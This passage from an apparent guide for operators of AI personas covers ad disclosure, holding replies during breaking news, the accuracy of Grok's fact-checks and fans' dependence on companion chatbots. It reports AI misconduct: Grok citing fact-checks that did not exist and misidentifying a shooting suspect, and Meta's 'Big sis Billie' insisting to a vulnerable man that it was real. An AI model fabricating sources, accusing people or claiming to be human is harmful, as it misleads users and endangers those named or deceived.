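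**Charity appeals.** A donation isn't a purchase, and the FTC has limited power over genuine non-profit organisations. A persona can raise money quickly after an earthquake, but fraudsters also set up fake appeals then. Staff should approve each charity and supply the link, because a model that searches for the link itself may find a fraudulent copy of the charity's site. The persona shouldn't claim to have donated or invent a victim to represent real ones.

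A fan with no connection to the manufacturer can write "even Grok says this cream works" without disclosing anything. But if the manufacturer reposts the remark, the FTC explains that it becomes an endorsement for which the manufacturer is liable. An excerpt also has to fairly reflect the persona's original statement, which may have been that the cream "works for some people, according to one small study".

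Brands may have to act even on praise they didn't ask for. Mondaq's *NAD Finds Brand Responsible To Try To Cause Take Down* describes a TikTok video in which an influencer called a Huda setting spray "the strongest setting spray ever" and compared it with a rival's. Huda hadn't requested or paid for the video, but the NAD held that Huda should have tried to get it taken down. Operators can therefore expect companies to ask them to correct a persona's flattering mistakes. These requests deserve as prompt a response as complaints about unflattering mistakes, and staff can post a public correction that brands and fans will find when they look up the original.

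### What disclosure does to trust and sales

The best evidence on actual purchases comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Customers who weren't told that the caller was a bot bought as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than those who didn't.

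This result is the strongest argument for requiring disclosure, though an advertiser could conclude from it that disclosure is bad for business. If four out of five buyers change their minds when they learn a fact, the fact matters to them, and hiding it produces sales they wouldn't have agreed to had they known. The size of the effect may not carry over to personas. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and its customers received an unexpected call, whereas people who follow a virtual influencer often know what they are following and like it anyway.

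Experiments with influencers find smaller and more mixed effects, though they mostly measure what people say they would do. In *Unreal influence* (2022), Sands, Campbell and colleagues found that participants were as willing to follow an AI influencer as a human one. Participants trusted the AI less as a source but were more inclined to tell others about it. A persona may therefore be better at getting people to talk about a product than at convincing them to buy it.

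The type of claim seems to matter as well. Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2024), in *Making Sense?*, found that virtual influencers did worse when they described how a product feels, smells or tastes than when they described how it looks or sounds. Audiences apparently notice the problem that the NAD described, at least for claims that depend on having a body. The claims an honest operator has to give up are therefore also the ones that persuade least.

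Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023) found in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* that people intended to give less when they knew the face in a charity appeal was synthetic. A charity that uses an AI-generated image of a child must therefore choose between losing donations and hiding something donors care about. It can avoid both by using a photograph of its real work.

### A decision procedure and a worked example

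An operator can take each proposed endorsement through these steps:

1. **List the ties.** Include payments, shares, gifts, tokens and commissions. Refuse the deal if money would decide what the persona ranks first.
2. **Refuse what the persona shouldn't sell at all.** Medical treatments and investments belong here, and so does anything aimed at children that staff wouldn't defend to a parent.
3. **Remove claims of use, feeling and belief.** Check the pictures, voice and emojis as well as the words.
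4. **Get evidence for every remaining claim.** Someone on the staff has to read the test, not just the sponsor's summary.
5. **Put the labels in the post.** Say that it is an advertisement, who paid and that the speaker is an AI, in the audience's language. Add a synthetic performer notice if the figure looks human.
6. **Prepare for replies.** Staff write the post, but the model answers the questions under it and could easily add that it loves the product.

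Suppose Tarn, an imaginary shoe company, pays Harbour Media for a post from Juno. Its agency sends this text, with a video of Juno as a lifelike woman running through mud:

> I've run in the new Tarn 2 every morning this month and my knees have stopped hurting. Best trail shoe you can buy!

Juno has no knees, the second claim is medical, and "best" needs a comparison with other shoes. The agency offers to add "#ad #AI" and leave the rest alone. That discloses the payment, but the story about the knees is still false. Its next version drops the story:

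> Ad. Runners love the new Tarn 2. In a test, 41 out of 60 preferred it to their own shoes.

This is better until someone at Harbour reads the test. Tarn ran it, and the runners compared a new pair of Tarns with shoes they had worn for months. Almost any new shoe might have won. The number is accurate but the impression it gives isn't, so Harbour cuts it and looks for an independent review. The final version reads:

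> Ad: Tarn paid Harbour Media for this post. I'm an AI, so I haven't run in these. The Tarn 2 weighs 240 grams in size 42 and costs €130. *Hill Runner* magazine's testers liked its grip on mud but found it narrow. Full review: [link]

Tarn will probably ask Harbour to cut "but found it narrow" from the excerpt. Harbour should refuse, because the excerpt would then misrepresent the review. The video also has to change, because it uses a synthetic woman keeping her footing in the mud to demonstrate grip that nobody filmed. Harbour replaces it with footage of a real runner, and Juno introduces the clip under a permanent caption, "This performance features a synthetic performer."

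When a follower asks underneath whether the shoes are comfortable, Juno can answer:

> I can't tell, because I'm an AI. The magazine's testers found them narrow, so it's worth trying them on if you have wide feet. Tarn paid for the post above.

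## Answering during breaking news

When a bomb goes off, people tag a reply account within minutes and expect an immediate verdict, but the only material it can find may be the rumour they are asking about. Harbour's staff, by contrast, could read the shoe test before Juno posted anything about it. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) found that in early 2026 Grok answered requests for verification in a median of 59 seconds. A persona this fast needs something accurate to post when it doesn't know the answer. It can post a *holding reply*, which states what is not yet known and what conditions must be met before it will give a verdict.

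### Why the first hours are hard for a model

In October 2025 the American channel MSNBC showed footage of a "No Kings" protest against Donald Trump. Someone on X proposed a Community Note, a user-written correction that X shows under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The note claimed that the footage dated from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished assessing it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Grok told users that "multiple fact-checks" supported the 2017 date. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* explains that no such fact-checks existed, only the proposed note, which gave no evidence for the date. Grok was giving the correct date two days later.

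During breaking news, an unsupported claim can seem to have several sources because many people have repeated it. A search returns the copies as separate results, often with nothing to show that they share an origin. Reporters also mistake repetition for confirmation. In January 2011 the US broadcaster NPR wrongly announced that Gabrielle Giffords, a congresswoman whom a gunman had shot in Arizona, was dead. Both of NPR's sources were passing on what they had heard, and other news organisations then repeated NPR's report.

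A model can also give a wrong answer based on accurate reports. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok told users that an AI-made video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real. It relied on coverage of the conflict by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. That coverage was accurate but wasn't about the video.

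Questions about breaking news sometimes contain a false detail. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions about real news in which one detail had been altered. One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that had come from a different organisation. Four chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly. Grok 4 did best and GPT-5 worst. The test was small, with about 100 altered questions per model, all in English, and newer models may do better. But one should expect false details in the first hour of a news story, when people ask, for example, about an arrest that hasn't happened.

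### What the accuracy studies measured

Chatbots looked much better in the main part of the same study. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions in six languages, based on each day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. The questions were multiple-choice, and in a one-day check accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write their own answers. More than 70% of the errors came from searches that found nothing useful or the wrong page. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages, so an operator may have to use holding replies for longer in some languages.

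BBC journalists had already published the answers to all of those questions, so the scores show how well chatbots answer once a newsroom has established the facts. A test from August 2026 has the same limitation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, some only weeks old, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". But NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, had already fact-checked the stories.

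Results are worse for claims that are still circulating. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. But the chatbots may have improved between January and August, or the January claims may have been harder.

An earlier NewsGuard audit found that chatbots repeated false claims more often as they stopped declining to answer. In August 2024, they gave no answer to 31% of its questions and repeated false claims in 18% of cases. A year later, they answered every question and repeated false claims in 35% of cases. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase to the chatbots' greater willingness to answer and the addition of web access, both of which also made them more useful for other questions.

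In the broadest study, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Problems with sources affected 31% of the answers and factual inaccuracies only 20%, so the 45% is not an error rate.

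Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fakes and false claims before and after it wrote about them. It counted 39 major errors in five months, and some persisted after its fact-checks came out. For a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a few gave inconsistent answers.

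Models check facts better when they are given the evidence than when they have to search for it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked. Web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score. During a breaking story, staff can do something similar by writing a short file of confirmed facts for the persona to use.

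### How Grok compares with professional fact-checkers

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and two co-authors studied Grok's fact-checks on X. In the latest version of their paper, from September 2026, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3%).

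Other figures still circulate. An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, gave 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, which made Grok look clearly worse. But that version used only 100 posts, and chance alone can move a percentage from a sample that size by about ten points in either direction. With 188 posts, chance can still move the percentage by about seven points. The count of requests to Grok and another bot, Perplexity, has also changed, from almost 1.4 million in the version that Indicator covered to about 1.67 million and then 1.56 million.

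These results don't show that Grok is right 58% of the time, because professionals agree on only six posts in ten, so many of the posts evidently have no clear answer. They also don't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker, who can take a day over a claim, show the evidence, or decide that nobody can judge it yet.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. Among posts that Grok labeled either true or false, it labeled 51.4% true. This figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, though in a sample, Perplexity's model gave the same verdict for 84% of the posts labeled true and 80% of those labeled false. A persona shouldn't assume that a post is false because someone questions it, since people seem to question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones.

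Two other figures from the study matter more in the first hours. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered about, and only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A reader who sees "reports confirm" can't tell whether the reports come from several newspapers or are all copies of one post.

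### Grok and Community Notes

X's two ways of checking posts have nearly opposite strengths. The figures below come from Wack and Warren's sample of questioned posts, except for the last row, which combines view counts from Bobek and colleagues with how X displays notes.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median of 59 seconds after the question | Median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
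| Coverage | Answers recovered for 83% of questions | A visible note on 3.3% of posts |
| Can it confirm a true post? | Yes | No, X only displays notes that call a post misleading |
| Check before publication | None | Agreement among raters who usually disagree |
| Audience | Mostly a few dozen people in the thread | Everyone who sees the post |

Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending questioned posts as accurate, and X's rules kept all of them hidden. Grok can confirm true reports for readers, which Community Notes can't do under those rules.

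In Bobek and colleagues' data from spring 2025, the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. Users had already asked Grok in 85.7% of the cases where such a note appeared. But requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post, so a persona that gives only holding replies for the first hour may disappoint fewer people than its operator fears. Requests probably come sooner after a major attack.

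Grok may also be drawing contributors away from Community Notes, which would leave it with fewer notes to learn from. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get notes.

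### Whether readers believe the verdict

A wrong verdict would matter less if people ignored it. In the two-part study *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each headline with a chatbot, and rate their trust again. The researchers had given each chatbot either left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions.

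| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. As the last row shows, a holding reply of "unverifiable" also mostly lowered trust, which is helpful when the headline is false but harmful when it is true.

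The chatbot's politics made little difference to these results. But *@Grok Is This True?* reports that in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when people knew the fact-checks came from Grok, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. The most likely explanation is that people were reacting to Grok's reputation and its owner. A persona with a politically divisive owner may therefore fail to convince part of its audience even when it is right, which is another reason to link to a source that those readers might accept.

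### Five cases

In July 2024, Grok gave false ballot deadlines for nine states, implying that Kamala Harris couldn't replace Joe Biden on the ballot there. Grok was then a private chatbot for paying subscribers, but screenshots of the claim reached millions of people. Grok repeated it for more than a week, according to the state officials who complained. The deadlines had been set before the news broke, and any of the nine states could have supplied the correct date. Juno takes voting dates only from the election authority, and the same approach therefore suits any law, deadline or procedure that people ask about because of breaking news.

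A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Grok told some users that Kirk had survived. Before the police announced an arrest, X users accused a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. Grok repeated the accusation, said he was a registered Democrat from Utah, and credited CNN and the *New York Times*, neither of which had reported it. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. Users also asked Grok to "enhance" the FBI's photos of the wanted man. The resulting images changed his face and clothes, and a sheriff's office in Utah shared one of them.

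Waiting for officials would have protected the banker, but officials make mistakes too. On the evening of the shooting, the FBI's director announced "the subject" was in custody, and less than two hours later he said the man had been released. A persona should therefore say which official announced such news and when, rather than state it as fact.

The best measurement of Grok's inconsistency comes from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. After Iran's strikes on Israel, an AI-made video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged people to check it with Grok, and Grok contradicted him. Other users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers accepted the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport, according to DFRLab. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within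 the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though a few answers were still wrong.

Grok handled another rumour in the same war well. A post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, Grok consistently said that it couldn't verify this. So models can already give holding replies, but they don't do so reliably, especially when shown a convincing video.

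The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far more plentiful and reached far more people than in earlier conflicts, and that Grok had a mixed record of checking it. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) recounts that in March, users asked Grok about footage of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station that someone had posted as a scene from Tel Aviv. Grok replied that it was Tel Aviv, and told other users that a genuine photo of the fire was AI-made. Greater suspicion of images would have prevented the first error but made the second more likely.

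The fake video about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, appeared in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. During a campaign, the delay before a correction matters more than usual. If a Community Note takes 21 hours, a fake posted on the eve of a vote may get its note after the polls have closed. A denial from the candidate's campaign isn't enough either, because a campaign has reason to deny a damaging video whether or not it is real. A persona can check whether the clip has a date, a place, a longer version or a second recording from another angle. If it finds none of these, it could reply:

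> I can't confirm this is real. I've found no date, place or full recording for it. Until someone produces one, I'd treat it as unproven, and I'd be wary of sharing it before the vote.

### When a holding reply does more good than a verdict

Rumours keep spreading while the persona gives holding replies. An operator can estimate the trade-off between waiting and giving a verdict by averaging the two parts of He and colleagues' experiment over true and false headlines. On average, a correct verdict moved trust 0.91 points in the right direction, a wrong one moved it 0.68 points in the wrong direction, and "unverifiable" moved it 0.18 points in the right direction.

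Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong. Some errors do more harm than a loss of trust, so let *k* be how many times as heavily the operator counts a wrong answer. Then, per question,

value of a verdict = 0.91 × (1 − *e*) − 0.68 × *k* × *e*

value of a holding reply = 0.18

Suppose a persona gets 10,000 questions about an attack in the first hour and 4,000 in the sixth. Assume that 30% of its verdicts are wrong in the first hour, close to Grok's error rate on the airport video, and 10% in the sixth.

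| | Hour one | Hour six |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if it always gives a verdict | 3,000 | 400 |
| Value of verdicts, ordinary claim (*k* = 1) | 4,300 | 3,000 |
| Value of verdicts, false safety advice (*k* = 5) | −3,800 | 1,900 |
| Value of verdicts, accusing a named person (*k* = 20) | −34,400 | −2,200 |
| Value of holding replies | 1,800 | 700 |
| Value of no reply | 0 | 0 |

For ordinary claims, giving a verdict is better than giving a holding reply even in the first hour, despite 3,000 wrong answers. A persona that refuses to say anything about a major event until the next morning is therefore probably too cautious. Holding replies become better in the first hour if the operator counts a wrong answer a little more than twice as heavily as a right one, and in the sixth hour if it counts a wrong answer more than nine times as heavily. The persona should wait on accusations in both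 hours, but on safety advice only in the first.

The values of *k* are moral judgments that the operator has to make and defend. The calculation also assumes that half the claims are true, as Grok's verdicts suggest for doubted posts in general. If nearly all the rumours about an event are false, holding replies are better at any error rate above about 20%, even with *k* at 1. Grok's error rate on the airport video was higher than that. The trust figures come from private chats about headlines and may not apply to a crowded thread.

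Silence scores zero because it changes nobody's mind, so on average it does worse than a holding reply. But calling a true warning, such as an evacuation order, "unverifiable" could be worse than silence because people may trust the warning less. The persona should answer questions about immediate danger with a link to the emergency services' announcements, even while it withholds judgment on everything else.

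### A procedure with triggers

Newsrooms already have habits for this situation. Reuters tells its journalists to be first but above all to be right. Editors ask how a source knows something, attribute what they can't confirm, and publish the facts in stages. A persona can follow the same practice if its operator turns it into rules that software can apply:

1. Switch to event mode when questions about one place or person reach ten times their usual rate within 15 minutes, or when a major news agency sends an alert about deaths, an attack or a disaster. Staff can also switch it on by hand. These thresholds are starting points, to adjust against the persona's own traffic.
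2. In event mode, give holding replies about who did it, why, how many died and whether footage is real. Other subjects continue as normal.
3. Give a verdict only when two sources have each obtained the information for themselves. Forty websites carrying one agency report count as one source. A proposed Community Note doesn't count at all.
4. Name no suspect until the police or prosecutors have done so publicly. In Britain, wait for a charge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people under investigation can generally expect privacy until then. Don't identify anyone from a photo or "enhance" one.
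5. Treat the event and the footage as separate questions. A real explosion doesn't make a video of it real.
6. Put a time, with the time zone, on every claim that could change.
7. Staff keep a file of confirmed facts, each with its source and time, and the persona uses it before any search result. They review the file at least hourly and release each subject from holding once the evidence is in.

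An operator with nobody on duty can't carry out the last step. Its persona should stay in event mode and send people to official pages and news organisations until someone arrives.

Suppose there has been a shooting in the imaginary town of Larkham, and a user tags Juno under a post that names a local teacher as the gunman. "This is unverified" would be accurate but would give readers nothing to go on, and "there is no evidence against" the teacher would repeat the name. Juno could post:

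> As of 14:05 Irish time, police say two people are injured and they haven't named a suspect. This post gives no source for its accusation, so I won't repeat the name. I'll answer once police name someone. Their updates are here: [link]

The reply gives the available facts, what the post lacks and what would change the answer. It may avoid some of the loss of trust that "unverifiable" caused in the experiment, but nobody has tested that. "I'll answer once police name someone" is also a promise, so Juno's software has to record the thread and return to it.

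### Correcting an answer in the original thread

The Associated Press tells its staff to correct mistakes on social media as quickly and openly as mistakes anywhere else, and to explain what was wrong. A persona should post the correction directly under its wrong answer, because a new post on its profile won't reach the people who read the thread. It should begin with the error:

> Correction, 16:40 Irish time: At 14:10 I said this video showed today's shooting in Larkham. That was wrong. It shows a police exercise from 2023, according to the force that filmed it: [link]

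For most errors, the wrong answer should stay up with the correction beneath it, so that people who have seen a screenshot can find both. But a false accusation does more harm with each new reader, so staff should replace it with a correction that doesn't name the accused person. They should also offer that person a statement to show to others, since deleting the answer doesn't remove the screenshots.

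One mistake usually leads to many wrong replies. Correcting only the first wrong answer about the airport video would have left dozens of others in place. Staff need to search the persona's log for every reply that made the same claim, in every language, and correct each one. If the log shows that the persona is still repeating the claim, staff should add the correction to the file of confirmed facts before posting any more corrections. Otherwise, the persona may contradict those corrections in the next thread. Its supervisors should decide whether to take it offline while staff make the corrections.

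## Limiting fans' dependence on the persona

Some people who first tag a persona to ask about the news come back later just to talk to it. For most, this is harmless and often pleasant. A few come to rely on it in ways that make them lose sleep, money or friends. The operator can see how often each person returns, so it may notice the problem before anyone else does.

### What changes when the figure answers

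In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an essay on radio and television hosts, whom they called "personae". A host who chats to the camera as if to one person gives viewers a "seeming face-to-face relationship", a phrase *Attachment to Media Characters* quotes from the essay. Horton and Wohl named this *parasocial interaction*. A *parasocial relationship* is the lasting sense of closeness that can grow out of it. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's.

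Horton and Wohl's most striking case was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as though he were her lover. Thousands of men wrote to her to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl considered a fan's tie to a persona unhealthy only when it replaced the fan's life among other people.

"Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction" (1956) described the interaction between audiences and media performers as "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". When an AI persona replies to fans, the interaction is no longer one-sided, and if the persona remembers earlier conversations, the relationship can develop. But the operator, not the fan, decides what the persona remembers, when it is available, what it costs and whether it will exist next month. A fan may also lose sleep over a quarrel with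 a persona that is talking with a hundred thousand other people.

A persona in a private chat always has time to reply to a fan. Human streamers answer fans too, but their time is limited, so they eventually ignore a fan who wants too much. This disappoints the fan but is probably good for them.

### Telling enjoyment, attachment and dependence apart

If an operator cancels a persona's streams for a week, a fan who merely *enjoys* them watches something else. An *attached* fan misses the persona, perhaps badly, and complains in the fan forum, but still goes to work and sees friends. A *dependent* fan is restless without the streams, or has already tried and failed to cut down, or has neglected something important to keep up with them.

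Time spent watching is a poor guide to whether a fan depends on the persona. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, 53% of 334 surveyed fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama watched the streams or related videos almost daily, but people watch soap operas that often too. Strong affection isn't a reliable sign either. What the fan has given up matters more, but an operator can rarely see that. It can see someone chatting at four in the morning on most weekdays, deleting an account and reopening it the next day, or writing "you're the only one I talk to". Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as working night shifts, so a single one shouldn't trigger anything drastic.

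### What the trials and surveys found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

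People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month slightly lonelier than their starting scores would predict (a regression coefficient of 0.03). They also socialised less (−0.05) and depended on the chatbot more (0.10). But participants chose how long to talk, and feeling lonely that month could have led them to talk longer. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain those changes.

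The comparison between voices is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. Among people who talked for equal lengths of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than those who typed. But the engaging voice also kept people talking longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. A comparison at equal lengths leaves out any effect of that extra time, so it doesn't rule out that charming personas increase dependence. Dependence was also low to begin with, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are already dependent.

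Those people are few, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges in the accompanying usage study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). For the study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated checks on more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. An average over all fans can hide such a small group, as Xiaoice's conversation score did.

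In trials with more than 3,500 people, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with users (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health. An operator who tones down a gushing persona may therefore make it more attractive, and should measure the result before calling the change a safeguard.

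Not every trial suggests that AI companions encourage compulsive use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The best recent source on longer-term effects is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat privately with invented characters. The researchers surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users mostly stayed heavy users. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), which in turn was associated with lower well-being. The path from early use through later use to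 well-being was very weak (−0.03). Because the researchers asked about current chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or filled a gap that friends had left. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, which is evidence against describing such services as inescapable.

There is good evidence that AI companions help people in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), who had romantic relationships with AI, also thought the relationships had benefited them. One participant said her companion nudged her to take her medication more regularly. Another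 said his helped him manage stress so well that he gave up both his medication and his therapy. He considered this a success, and it may have been, but a fan's satisfaction isn't enough to show that a persona has helped them.

All of these findings come from private conversations. There is less research on public personas, and most of it is about why people like them. In an experiment with 179 people, Stein, Breves and Anders (2022) found no significant difference between the parasocial responses to a human influencer and to a virtual one. The Neuro-sama study found that fans value the character's consistency more than any resemblance to a human, but it didn't test whether anyone was worse off.

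A public setting might protect fans from becoming dependent on the persona. The persona seldom remembers them individually, and they meet each other, so a fan who loses interest in the persona may keep the friends. A public setting might also increase dependence if fans compete for the persona's attention. Nobody has followed the fans of a public persona for long enough to know whether the setting helps or harms them.

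### Big sis Billie and Character.AI

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man cognitively impaired by a stroke, packed a suitcase to go to New York and visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. Meta had launched the character in 2023 with the face of the model Kendall Jenner, then dropped that version but left a variant running in Messenger. Reuters, which obtained the conversation, reported that the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him it was real, and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

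The immediate cause was a fall, and his family had already been worried about his memory. But although the chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, Billie's first few texts had pushed it off the screen. A label at the top of a conversation is little use to someone if the persona later tells them it is a real person. The persona also invited him to a place, which no label would excuse. Months later, Reuters found Billie still flirting with users.

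In Character.AI's best-known case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the many lawsuits that followed. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

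Before the settlement, in November 2025, the company ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18, after a few weeks of shrinking daily limits, and offered them guided stories instead. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The age rule is stricter than most operators will want for a public persona, but the reasoning still applies. A teenager can watch a character perform or steer a story without confiding in that character late at night.

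### Five million fans

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. It was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to dependence than to ordinary fondness. For a persona that five million fans use every week, the same share gives

5,000,000 × 0.0015 = 7,500 fans a week.

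The yearly figure is 7,500 if the same people are counted every week and 390,000 if they are different people every week. The share itself is probably too high for an account that answers questions in open threads, where Mei and colleagues saw little emotional dependence, and too low for a romantic character in private chats.

Identifying individual dependent fans is harder than estimating how many there are. Suppose very good software recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 6,750 dependent fans and 49,925 others, so only 12% of its warnings would be right. Spending two minutes on each warning would take staff about 1,900 hours a week, the work of 47 full-time employees.

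An automatic response therefore must not harm someone flagged by mistake. Suggesting a break meets this requirement, but locking the account or writing to a relative doesn't. The figures are also a reason to change the persona for everybody. If it never makes anyone feel guilty for leaving, all 7,500 benefit without anyone having to identify them.

### Whether adults may choose such ties

One objection to limiting a persona's affection is that the operator is treating lonely adults like children, and may be taking away the best company they have. Adults are free to spend their evenings on a football club, a religious order or a hopeless relationship. Many people who are close to an AI character say that it helps them, and the average harms in the studies are small.

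Much of this is right, and it counts against banning such characters for adults, but it is a weaker argument against rules for the operator. Wongbandue chose to visit a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman, so he didn't know what he was choosing. A fan who stays because the persona sounded hurt hasn't chosen freely either. Rules against false claims, pressure and sudden withdrawal leave the fan's options open and restrict only how the operator may influence the fan.

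A rule against romance is different because it removes something that some adults want. The best reason for the rule is that a mass-audience persona also talks to 13-year-olds. An operator that wants to sell romance can offer it to adults as a separate product, with age checks and a different name.

### Whether the companion laws reach a public persona

China, California and New York regulate AI companions, and each defines them differently.

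| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| What makes a system a companion | Continuous emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Human-like replies and the ability to meet social needs over repeated contact | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue, all together |
| Reminders | Every two hours of continuous use | Every three hours, for known minors | At the start and every three hours |
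| Notice before the service ends | Required, with no set length | Not required | Not required |
| Covers a reply account such as @grok? | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
| Covers a livestreamed character? | Yes, if it offers viewers continuing emotional support | Arguable | Only if it remembers viewers and asks about their feelings |
| Covers private chats with a character? | Yes, if the emotional interaction continues | Yes | Usually |

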